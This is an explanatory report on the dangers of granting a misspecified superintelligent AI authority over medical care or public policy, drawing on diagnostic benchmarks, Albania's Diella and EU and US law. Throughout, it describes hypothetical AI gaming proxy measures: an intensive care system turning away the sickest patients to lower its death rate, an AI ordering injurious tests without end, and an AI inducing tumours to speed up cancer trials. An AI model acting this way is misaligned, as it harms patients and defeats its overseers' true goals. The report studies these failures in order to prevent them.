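# The Risks of Giving a Wrongly Specified Superintelligent System Authority over Medical Treatment or Public Policy

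## What superintelligence, authority and improper programming mean here

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts in almost all fields. No existing system is generally recognised as one, but AI safety researchers ask what could go wrong if a health service or government gave a superintelligence with faulty goals or limits power over medical treatment or public policy. Such a system would be dangerous even without hostile intent if it faithfully carried out a bad instruction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation among the sources of dangerous behaviour that involve no malice.

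Authority is the power to have a decision take effect. A system can hold it at three levels: advising, deciding under human review, and deciding alone. Authority is separate from capability because people grant it, and they can grant it to a crude formula as easily as to a highly capable system.

### Superintelligence and the systems of 2026

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe superintelligence as general AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities, and they assume its arrival to study the consequences. Many writers describe an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use that term for a system that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, so by their definition AGI and superintelligence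 differ in degree. Narrow AI is easier to distinguish from superintelligence. A program that reads chest X-rays better than any radiologist cannot draft a budget, negotiate with a ministry or find a loophole in its own instructions. A superintelligence could do all of these, and that breadth would make a mistake in its goals hard to contain.

People disagree about how close current systems are. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many observers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. AI coding agents play a crucial part in building new AI systems, yet capabilities advance unevenly. Rendall and colleagues describe the available measurements as imprecise and often off target, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle.

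Frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose systems) have done very well in medicine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care, including on the records of patients already treated at a Boston emergency department. Google has gone further by testing its system AMIE in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched, according to Inc. Russia.

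### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

Microsoft used the boldest label, "medical superintelligence". *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In October 2026 the company published a peer-reviewed evaluation in *Science*, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called the result a step toward "medical superintelligence", according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The words "path" and "step" imply progress toward superintelligence, not that Microsoft has achieved it.

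*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a layer on top of a language model that has the model play five medical roles. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and the others choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the work. After the roles debate, the system asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

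The main test cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints lightly edited transcripts of hospital case conferences. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes these as diagnostic puzzles that end in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Nori and colleagues turned 304 of them into a question-and-answer game. The player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model acting as gatekeeper holds the whole file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the file has no answer, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. Another model, the judge, marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as correct. Physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. This check matters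 because the judge ran on o3, the same OpenAI model that powered the best-scoring panel, which might look like a conflict.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors | Could the doctors look things up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases, 2025 preprint | 85.5% | 19.9% (on 56 of the cases) | No |
| 304 journal cases, 2026 study | 83.2% | 36.1% | Yes |
| 325 emergency records, 2026 study | 80.3% | 46.8% | Yes |

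The 2026 figures in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* come from a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large. But the comparison did not include specialists or hospital teams, who would normally take such cases. Much of the score also comes from the underlying models. UA.News reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, reached 78.9% on the journal cases at an estimated $8,400 in tests per case. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but it did not significantly improve results on the emergency records.

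Success on these files does not establish competence in care. Every patient in the journal set was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease in people who have none. That rate matters a great deal in an ordinary clinic. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a serious disease and a system wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would send 495 people for needless tests, almost five for every patient with the disease.

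The emergency records are closer to daily practice, but they were also selected. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* notes that the set covers only patients who were admitted to the hospital with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the official diagnosis in 13. Unless those 71 were unusual, some of the other official diagnoses are probably wrong too, which makes the scores of both the doctors and the machine less reliable. The researchers scored only the diagnoses, not the safety of any treatment or what later happened to patients.

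King and Nori wrote that the system was not approved for clinical use and that they needed evidence from real clinical settings. Microsoft and a Boston hospital plan to collect such evidence by comparing the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions for patients who receive their usual care. Suleyman already expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). Even with a perfect result, MAI-DxO would still be a narrow system by the definition above, because diagnosis is only one task within the field of medicine.

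### Three ways to get the programming wrong

Developers now mostly train AI systems from data, or with the help of other AI systems, and write few of the rules by hand. "Improper programming" therefore covers more here than a mistyped line of code. People give these systems a mixture of written instructions, a score to raise, examples to learn from and constraints. The true goal is what the people responsible want the system to bring about, including the limits they want it to stay within. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the system pursues in place of the true goal. A specification error is a gap between the true goal and the rules, proxy, examples or constraints that the system receives.

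**A wrong goal or rule.** One real care-management algorithm ranked patients by their healthcare spending, as a proxy for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the algorithm misjudged their risk. Ueda, Walston and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* that switching from cost to clinical indicators made the results dramatically more equitable. In public policy, a ministry might tell a system to reduce the number of people who claim unemployment benefit. The system could meet that goal by creating jobs, or by making the claim form so difficult that people give up.

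**A sound goal, wrongly learned.** Ueda and colleagues note that models trained in one hospital often perform worse in another because the patients or imaging protocols differ. The developers specified the right goal, but the model learned patterns that held only where it was trained. A more capable model might well cope better with the change. More capability would not help a hypothetical job-placement system that is meant to find people lasting work but learns the wrong aim. Its training records come from boom years, when almost any job lasted, so it learns to get people into the first vacancy. In a recession it keeps doing this efficiently, even though the jobs vanish within weeks, and a more capable version would only fill those vacancies more effectively.

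A system can be improperly programmed because its instructions leave out a limit. King and Nori remark that an AI system without cost constraints might order every possible test, regardless of expense, discomfort or delay. In government, a system told to reduce road deaths, with no limits to protect privacy or freedom of movement, could satisfy that instruction by banning cars at night or constantly tracking every driver.

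One way to tell the faults apart is to ask whether the system would still cause harm if it followed its instructions exactly. If it would, the instructions contain a wrong goal or lack a limit, and someone has to rewrite them. If the instructions are sound but the system departs from them, the fault is in its training, and rewriting the instructions will not fix it.

All three faults leave room for reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails or damages the true goal. Let *P* be an action's proxy score and *U* the real worth of its outcome. A system hacks its reward when it prefers action *a* to action *b* because *P*(*a*) > *P*(*b*), although *U*(*a*) < *U*(*b*). Ueda and colleagues give the example of a hospital system told to minimise deaths in intensive care, which might refuse to admit the sickest patients. In an invented case, 20 of 100 intensive care patients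 die, a rate of 20%. Of the ten sickest, eight die even with the best care and two survive. If the system turns those ten away, the unit has 12 deaths among 90 patients and its rate falls to about 13%. But all ten patients turned away die elsewhere, so total deaths rise from 20 to 22.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals and respects the limits intended by its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. Ueda and colleagues divide alignment work into a technical part, turning human values into a specification that a machine can follow, and a normative part, deciding which values to specify and whose.

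### Would a superintelligence know better?

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Ueda and colleagues set out in their review, a system's degree of intelligence has no intrinsic bearing on its goals. An extraordinarily clever system could therefore pursue a trivial or harmful goal. A superintelligence would presumably understand that the hospital wanted living patients and not a flattering statistic, but it would not necessarily act on that understanding.

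The main philosophical objection goes back to Kant. If reason can discover moral truths, then a mind that reasons better than people do should discover more of them. And if recognising that an act is wrong gives a mind a motive not to do it, this mind would refrain from wrong acts. The objection needs both steps, and defenders of the thesis mostly attack the second. They argue, following Hume, that reason works out how to reach an end but does not by itself supply one. On this view, a machine could predict all of a wise person's moral judgements and have no motive to act on them.

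Philosophers have not settled this question, but someone who must approve a medical system can hardly rely on the objection, because it would have to hold for trained machines at the level of capability being offered. The thesis also claims less than some people who use it suggest. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Ueda and colleagues go further than they need to when they call intellect and motivation "independent variables", since training shapes a system's abilities and aims together and the two may be correlated. The thesis still implies that we can't count on intelligence alone to correct a bad goal.

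### Why medicine and government are hard cases

The goals of medicine are harder to state completely than those of many machines, such as a lift, which should stop level with the floor. Survival, relief of symptoms, patient satisfaction and fairness can conflict, and Ueda and colleagues argue that no single metric can capture them all without losing something important. They describe a system that prolongs a dying patient's life through intensive treatment while ignoring the suffering this causes. In public policy, people also disagree about what the goals should be. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some ideologies treat economic equality as a central aim of the state while others give it little weight, so there may be no agreed true goal to specify.

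Results also come late. It may take years to learn whether a drug prevents strokes, and a school reform takes a generation to assess. Anyone who wants feedback sooner has to use a proxy, such as blood pressure or exam marks. The delay also gives an error time to spread before anyone can see it in the outcomes.

Finally, the people affected by the system's decisions often cannot opt out. An unconscious patient does not choose the hospital's software, and a citizen cannot decline a tax rule or a quarantine order. Customers who stop buying a product give its maker a rough warning that the product is bad. In medicine and public policy, that warning is weak or absent, and the people harmed by a specification error seldom wrote the specification.

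### The kinds of evidence

No one has given a recognised superintelligence this sort of authority, so all the evidence is indirect. Thought experiments are the evidence furthest from practice. The best known is Nick Bostrom's machine that consumes every resource it can to make paperclips. Ueda and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a system required to reach 100% diagnostic accuracy subjects every patient to exhaustive scans and invasive procedures. Thought experiments like these can show that an innocent-sounding goal permits a terrible plan, but not how likely a real system is to choose it.

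Formal models replace the story with stated assumptions and their consequences, which makes the assumptions easier to criticize. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*). The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. They note that there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

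Simulations and tests on old records yield real scores, but nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient after a different decision. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain and warns that it is not a causal simulator of alternative testing decisions. When a system orders a test that the patient never had, the benchmark replies that no result exists. Microsoft's gatekeeper supplies an invented result instead, but neither response shows what the test would have found in that patient.

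Experiments on frontier models can show that a general-purpose system behaves in a certain way, such as exploiting a flaw in its scoring. How far the finding applies to a much more capable successor is a matter of judgement. The only direct evidence of harm to real people comes from simpler systems used in practice, such as the algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. Investigators could expose its flaw fairly easily because its inputs were clear and its logic was simple, but Ueda and colleagues expect the same kind of flaw to be much harder to find in a superintelligence. The case is therefore strong evidence that specification errors happen, but weak evidence about how soon anyone would notice one in a far more capable system. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly caution that evidence for one step in a chain of events, such as a faulty objective, does not automatically support the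 later steps, in which safeguards fail and the damage spreads.

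## Deciding how much authority to grant and who answers for it

Anyone who must approve such a system first needs a list of the decisions it would make. The items need to be more specific than "treating high blood pressure", which covers choosing a first drug, changing the dose, renewing a prescription and deciding which patients a doctor sees this week. A mistake in each of these does a different kind of damage. The approver then picks one of the three levels of authority for each item: advising, deciding under human review, or deciding alone.

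The list should also include items that are easy to leave off because people often don't think of them as decisions. A system that sorts cases into "routine" and "needs a human" decides alone on every case it treats as routine. If a recommendation takes effect when the reviewer fails to respond within a day, the system decides alone whenever the reviewer is too busy to respond in time. The order of a queue on a screen and the facts shown beside each name also influence what people do.

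### Criteria for choosing a level

Reversibility determines whether anyone gets a second chance. A doctor can lower a dose next week, but nobody can undo a death.

The more widely a system is used, the more people its errors can harm. A doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's patients, but the same flaw in a system can harm patients on the same day in every hospital that uses it. A system that acts within seconds may save someone whose heart is failing, but it also leaves no time for anyone to object.

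The approver should also ask who would notice an error, and when. Specification errors are hard to notice. For example, an intensive care unit that turned away its sickest patients would report a falling death rate.

The person affected may be able to refuse the decision or appeal against it. Refusal protects them immediately, but an appeal works only if they know about the decision, get reasons for it and reach someone with the power to change it. According to Jukni's *Technological Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, include a right to understand and challenge a harmful algorithmic outcome.

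The criteria interact, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose a system makes *r* faulty decisions a day, and people need *T* days to notice and *S* more days to stop it. Then *r*(*T* + *S*) people receive a faulty decision before the system stops. With 40 faulty prescriptions a day, 60 days to notice and five to stop, that is 2,600 people. If pharmacists notice within two days, it is 280. A decision that people could easily reverse still does lasting damage if nobody knows that it needs reversing. Letting the worst rating cap the level of authority is safer than using an average.

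The table applies the criteria to four decisions. The ratings are based on reasoning, because no one has tested a superintelligence on any of them.

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Whom does a faulty rule reach? | How much time is there? | Would anyone notice an error? | Can the person refuse or appeal? | Highest sensible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Usually | Every patient on the drug | Days | Some errors | Can refuse | Deciding alone, within narrow limits |
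| Withdrawing life support | No | Every similar patient | Usually hours or days | Rarely | Only through family or earlier stated wishes | Advising |
| Awarding a public contract | Until signature, then at a cost | Bidders and taxpayers | Weeks | Often, if bidders see the reasons | Can appeal | Deciding under review |
| Setting a national benefit rule | On paper | Everyone who claims | Months | Slowly | Can seldom appeal against the rule itself | Advising |

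A stable patient on a blood-pressure drug can measure their blood pressure at home and can decline to take the tablet. Other errors stay hidden, because some common blood-pressure drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels without symptoms, and some can harm a fetus. A sensible grant of authority would let the system renew the drug when the patient has a recent blood test, no new medicines and no pregnancy, and would send everyone else to a clinician. These limits reduce the number of cases the system handles, and requiring a blood test also improves the decision's weakest rating. Utah is already piloting AI renewals, and its Medical Licensing Board has called for the pilot's immediate suspension, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

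Withdrawing life support can hide a wrong prediction. If a system predicts that an unconscious patient will not recover, and doctors then withdraw ventilation, the patient dies and the record seems to confirm the prediction. Waiting to discuss the decision first usually does little harm compared with acting on a wrong prediction. It may even be wise to have the system give a prognosis and its uncertainty but no recommendation, because the choice depends heavily on what the patient would have accepted.

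Companies that lose a bid for a public contract have money at stake, so they will search for mistakes in the decision. European Union rules generally give them at least ten days to do this between the award and the signature, but that time is of little use to a bidder who cannot see why another company won.

A government can amend a benefit rule, but that won't give people back the homes they lost in the meantime. Each claimant sees only one case, so a pattern of harm may take years to emerge. On appeal, a claimant can usually argue that an official misapplied the rule, but can much less often argue that the rule itself is bad. Democratic legitimacy is another reason to leave decisions about the rule to elected representatives.

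A fair objection is that these levels are too cautious, because without a machine the decision often comes late or not at all. Martin Varsavsky started Certuma, which is building an AI doctor, after waiting weeks for a dermatologist, and The Spokesman-Review reports him saying that half of US counties have no practising cardiologist. For a patient who can't get an appointment, a system that is occasionally wrong may well be better than running out of medication. This is a good reason to allow automatic prescription renewals, but not to allow automatic withdrawal of life support.

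The more general objection, that human vetoes would on average worsen the decisions of a superintelligence that outperforms the best experts, holds only if the system pursues the true goal. Its past record cannot show whether it does when the people who scored that record used the same faulty proxy.

### How an adviser comes to decide

The authority a system has in practice may differ from the level set in its approval document. An adviser has practical authority to the extent that its recommendation takes effect when the person in charge would otherwise have chosen differently. If its recommendation takes effect in nearly all such cases, the system is making the decisions, even if a person formally approves them.

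Sometimes people are unable to contradict the system. In a hypothetical benefits office, one official must approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the official can check only 24, and the other 176 take effect more or less as the system made them. Hiring more officials would solve that problem, but it would not help if the system were a superintelligence whose reasons they could not follow, however long they spent on them.

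In other cases people can object but are unwilling to. A doctor whose patient dies can point to the system's recommendation if they followed it, but has to defend the decision alone if they overrode it. Psychologists also describe automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should lead them to reject it. How often reviewers catch errors is a question about how oversight is designed.

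Even an unbiased doctor who is willing to disagree may have good reason to defer to the system. Suppose the system is right in 99% of yes-or-no decisions and the doctor in 95%, and their mistakes are independent. The system alone is right in 4.95% of cases (0.99 × 0.05), and the doctor alone is right in 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95), so when they disagree, the system is right about 84% of the time. A doctor who knows these figures and has nothing else to go on will always defer, and the doctor's review will catch none of the system's errors.

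That calculation applies the 99% to every kind of patient, but a system with a specification error is unlikely to be equally accurate for all of them. A system that counts survival and ignores suffering might be right about almost everyone but wrong about most people who are dying, and the doctor ought to overrule it for them. The doctor can't tell from the overall accuracy which patients belong to that group. It would be more useful to find out which goals and limits the system lacks, and to have a person decide the cases where they matter.

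A system's practical authority also tends to grow. A hospital that relies on a system for several years may stop hiring and training staff who can work without it. By then, its managers may find it hard to return to the original arrangement, even though no one approved the new one.

### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system the title of a public office. Its system, Diella, started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and gave it a role in public procurement, where the government promised that AI would end corruption in tenders (El País Uruguay, *Ministra albanesa creada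 con IA para combatir la corrupción*, 2026). When parliament confirmed the cabinet on 18 September, two large screens showed a recorded video in which an avatar in traditional dress said its decisions would be free of prejudice, favouritism and corruption.

The title did not specify which tender decisions Diella would make, at what level, or who would answer for them. President Bajram Begaj's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for its functioning, but El País Uruguay reports that no one ever designated a specific person as legally responsible for its decisions. Knowing who set up the software is of little help to a company that loses a tender, which needs to know who must justify the decision and who can reverse it.

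Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry and new duties for the prime minister without a constitutional or legal basis. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026, and the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

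The court published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the judges described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. They also held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and set no general rule that the court could review. The members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers, so the court never examined the merits of their complaint.

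The court nevertheless set out principles for AI in public administration, including that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the judges' conditions: a clear and foreseeable legal basis, human oversight, protection against algorithmic bias, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data. Responsibility always stays with the official or body that legally holds the power, and officials cannot use the technology as an excuse.

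Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the law on how the government is organised, and that the court should therefore have decided the case on its merits. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had analysed questions nobody had asked it. The principles are clear, but the court has not yet applied them to an actual tender decision.

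They also do not solve the problem of practical authority. The majority called Diella a tool because it has no legal capacity to act by itself. By that test, a far more capable system would also be a tool, even if officials signed every recommendation it made.

Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime alleges that managers at the agency AKSHI rigged tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros, supposedly in return for bribes. The agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, is among those charged, and a court placed her under house arrest. El País Uruguay reported in September 2026 that there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. The case is relevant because the people who build a procurement system can influence its results. They could write criteria that suit one bidder, and a perfectly impartial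 machine would apply them to everybody.

In November 2026 the Albanian government presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the state Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, AI will support every stage, but humans will still make the decisions. At the same event, Rama spoke of Diella overseeing the technical specifications, the calculation of spending ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids. These are most of the steps that determine who wins. An official who decides only at the end, using material the system has prepared, will need an independent way to check it.

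Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to "what was said at the beginning", the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen". By the criteria above, this is an improvement, because losing bidders are the most likely to find an error.

None of this is in operation. In September the head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. In November, Rama said in a speech that the government was ready to start building. Diella currently helps citizens find services and obtain documents. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives the government's own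 count of about 20,000 interactions a day. Diella therefore provides no evidence about how well an AI system awards contracts. It is useful as an institutional case because a government gave it a title before giving it decisions to make or naming its reviewers and the person responsible.

### What the law allows in the United States

Under US federal law, only a licensed practitioner can prescribe drugs, and the states decide who gets a licence. The Spokesman-Review reports that in mid-2026 neither the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Other countries have moved faster. In Argentina, for example, Certuma worked with the medical regulator to offer prescriptions and advice through a chatbot.

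A bill in the House of Representatives would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). His similar 2023 bill never left committee. The current bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

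By the criteria above, the bill's main weakness is that it would establish who may prescribe without setting limits on what they may prescribe. ABC News points out that the text doesn't specify the drugs or settings, or whether a physician must review the prescription. Stephan Fihn, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, told the medical news site MedPage Today that some of the drugs the bill could cover carry very low risk and others very high risk. A state or the FDA could add those limits, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

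The Cicero Institute, a think tank, is promoting a model state bill for pilots similar to Utah's. The investor Joe Lonsdale funds the institute and is a main funder of Certuma, which wants to become the first FDA-approved independent AI physician. Legislators should know that a backer of the bill would profit from it, though that does not make it a bad bill.

The FDA has a separate question to answer, which is whether a piece of software is a medical device. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease normally is. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

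- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

A system that prescribes alone fails the third condition, because no professional receives a recommendation. The fourth condition matters more for a superintelligence, because an adviser whose reasoning no doctor can follow would fail it even if a doctor signed every prescription. The fourth condition thus depends on whether people can judge the advice, not on the system's formal level of authority. However, the exemption concerns only device regulation, and the FDA can choose not to enforce its requirements against software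 it considers low-risk.

### What the law allows in Europe

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. Jukni notes that the law treats a system that recommends music differently from one that affects employment, education or public services. The high-risk group includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, and many medical devices that contain AI. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their training data, document the design and keep automatic logs. They must also build the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

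Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU originally set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, but an amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A health service that deploys a system before the duties apply would benefit from meeting the requirements early, because the system can already cause harm. The Act does not bind Albania, which is a candidate for EU membership, but Jukni notes that the European Commission has called on the country to align fully.

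The Act's list also has gaps. It covers a system that assesses one person's claim to a benefit, but its wording does not seem to cover a system that drafts the national rule officials use to assess all claims. It also does not mention the award of public contracts. Two of the four decisions in the table, including the one with the widest reach, may therefore fall outside the high-risk duties.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest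 the result. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" in Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant SCHUFA had scored, and the agency argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling gives legal weight to practical authority, because calling a system an adviser does not avoid Article 22 if others regularly do what it recommends.

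Article 22 protects individuals, so it too offers little against a bad general rule or to a company that has lost a tender.

### Who is liable when a system harms someone

A doctor who follows a system's bad recommendation generally remains liable for negligence if a reasonable doctor would have rejected it. This becomes harder to prove as systems improve, because following a system that usually outperforms experts may be what a reasonable doctor would do. The injured patient would then have to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer.

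A new Product Liability Directive is making claims against developers easier in the EU by treating software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the developer was careless. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

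Specification errors complicate any such claim. In the intensive care example, the developer may argue that the product did what the hospital asked, while the hospital may argue that a safe product would have refused or at least warned its staff. A contract between them can reduce this dispute by stating in advance who chose the goal, who was to supply the missing limits and who checked what the system learned in training, but it can't bind the patient, who never signed it.

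People harmed by a policy have weaker remedies. US law, for example, largely shields the federal government from claims for damages over discretionary policy choices. Someone who loses income under a badly designed benefit rule may be able to get the rule changed and still not recover the lost income.

The Albanian court's answer, that responsibility stays with the official who holds the power, at least gives the injured person someone to hold accountable. But it is fair to officials only if they have time to examine the system's recommendations, enough independent information to disagree with them, and the power to suspend the system. If the approver cannot find anyone who meets these conditions for a given decision, the system should not yet have authority over it.

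## Specifying the goal of medical treatment

After deciding who is accountable for a system's decisions, a health service must specify the system's goal. Doctors can work with a goal like "make patients healthier" because they fill in the rest from training, law and conversation with the patient. A system that optimises a goal needs a specification of how much of one benefit to give up for another.

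Suppose a 78-year-old woman has advanced lung cancer. Another course of chemotherapy would probably give her two more months of life, several weeks of them in bed. It costs $40,000, which could pay for home visits to dozens of other people. She would rather be well enough to go to her granddaughter's wedding. Survival favours the chemotherapy, while comfort, mobility and cost count against it. Whether it is fair depends on who else is waiting. Most doctors would let her wishes decide, but another patient with identical scans might choose the opposite. Any goal precise enough to optimise has to weigh all these considerations against each other, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero.

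### What common measures leave out

Health services already collect numbers that could serve as the goal, and a developer in a hurry would probably pick one of them.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | How a system could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality rate | Deaths in a defined group by a set date | Suffering, disability, deaths outside the group or after the date | Change who enters the group |
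| Quality-adjusted life years | Length of life, weighted by its quality | Who gains, and what this particular patient values | Pass over people whose extra years count for less |
| Satisfaction score | How patients felt about their care | Harm they cannot see, and the views of those who died | Prescribe whatever people ask for |
| Spending | Care that people received | Illness that nobody treated | Treat fewer people |

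The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is the most ambitious of the four, because it puts length and quality of life on one scale. If a person spends *t* years in a health state with quality weight *q*, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death, those years are worth *q* × *t* QALYs. This lets a health service compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. It also means that saving someone whose disability puts their quality weight at 0.6 yields 6 QALYs over ten years, while saving someone in full health yields 10. A committee that uses QALYs can see that this is unfair and depart from the result, but a system told only to maximise QALYs would always choose the person in full health. The weights are also a problem because they often come from surveys in which members of the public imagine an illness, and people who live with a condition often rate it less badly.

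### The intensive care example

A mortality target can reward an intensive care unit for turning away the sickest patients. In an invented example, doctors refer 200 patients to the unit. Of these, 160 have a 5% risk of death in the unit. The other 40 have a 50% risk if the unit admits them and 80% if it refuses them.

If the unit admits everyone, 8 of the 160 and 20 of the 40 die, for a total of 28 deaths and a unit mortality of 14%. If it refuses the 40, only 8 people die in the unit and its mortality falls to 5%, but 32 of the people it refused die elsewhere, so total deaths rise by 12 to 40.

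The benefit of a bed in the unit is the patient's risk of dying without it minus the risk with it, and the unit's mortality rate measures only the second. Admission lowers the risk for each of the 40 patients by 30 percentage points, which accounts for the twelve lives (40 × 0.30). Judged by the unit's mortality rate, however, these 40 are the worst patients to admit. If the other 160 would have a 7% risk on an ordinary ward, a bed lowers the risk for each of them by only two percentage points.

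Counting deaths among everyone referred would rank the two policies correctly, at 14% and 20%. A capable system could still improve that number by discouraging doctors from referring people who are likely to die. If the count stops after 30 days, the system could keep patients on ventilators until day 31. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are would let the system score better by recording them as sicker than they are. Every version of the measure also counts it as a failure when a patient who declined intensive care dies at home as she wished.

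### Two thought experiments

Ueda and colleagues' medical counterpart to the paperclip machine is a system with the goal of 100% diagnostic accuracy. It would keep ordering tests, because some doubt always remains and its goal gives injuries no weight. Suppose that a patient's diagnosis has an 8% chance of being wrong and that each further test halves this chance. The first test prevents 400 wrong diagnoses per 10,000 patients, but the seventh prevents only about six. If each test seriously injures one patient in 1,000, the seventh injures ten of those 10,000 patients. A doctor who considered a wrong diagnosis as bad as a serious injury would stop after the sixth test, but the system would continue.

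In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible. It reads the medical literature within hours, thinks of millions of untested compounds, and then induces tumours in every living person, because running all the trials at once is the quickest way to find out which compounds work. The people asked for speed but did not mention consent. A weak system given the same instruction could do little harm because it could not carry out such a plan.

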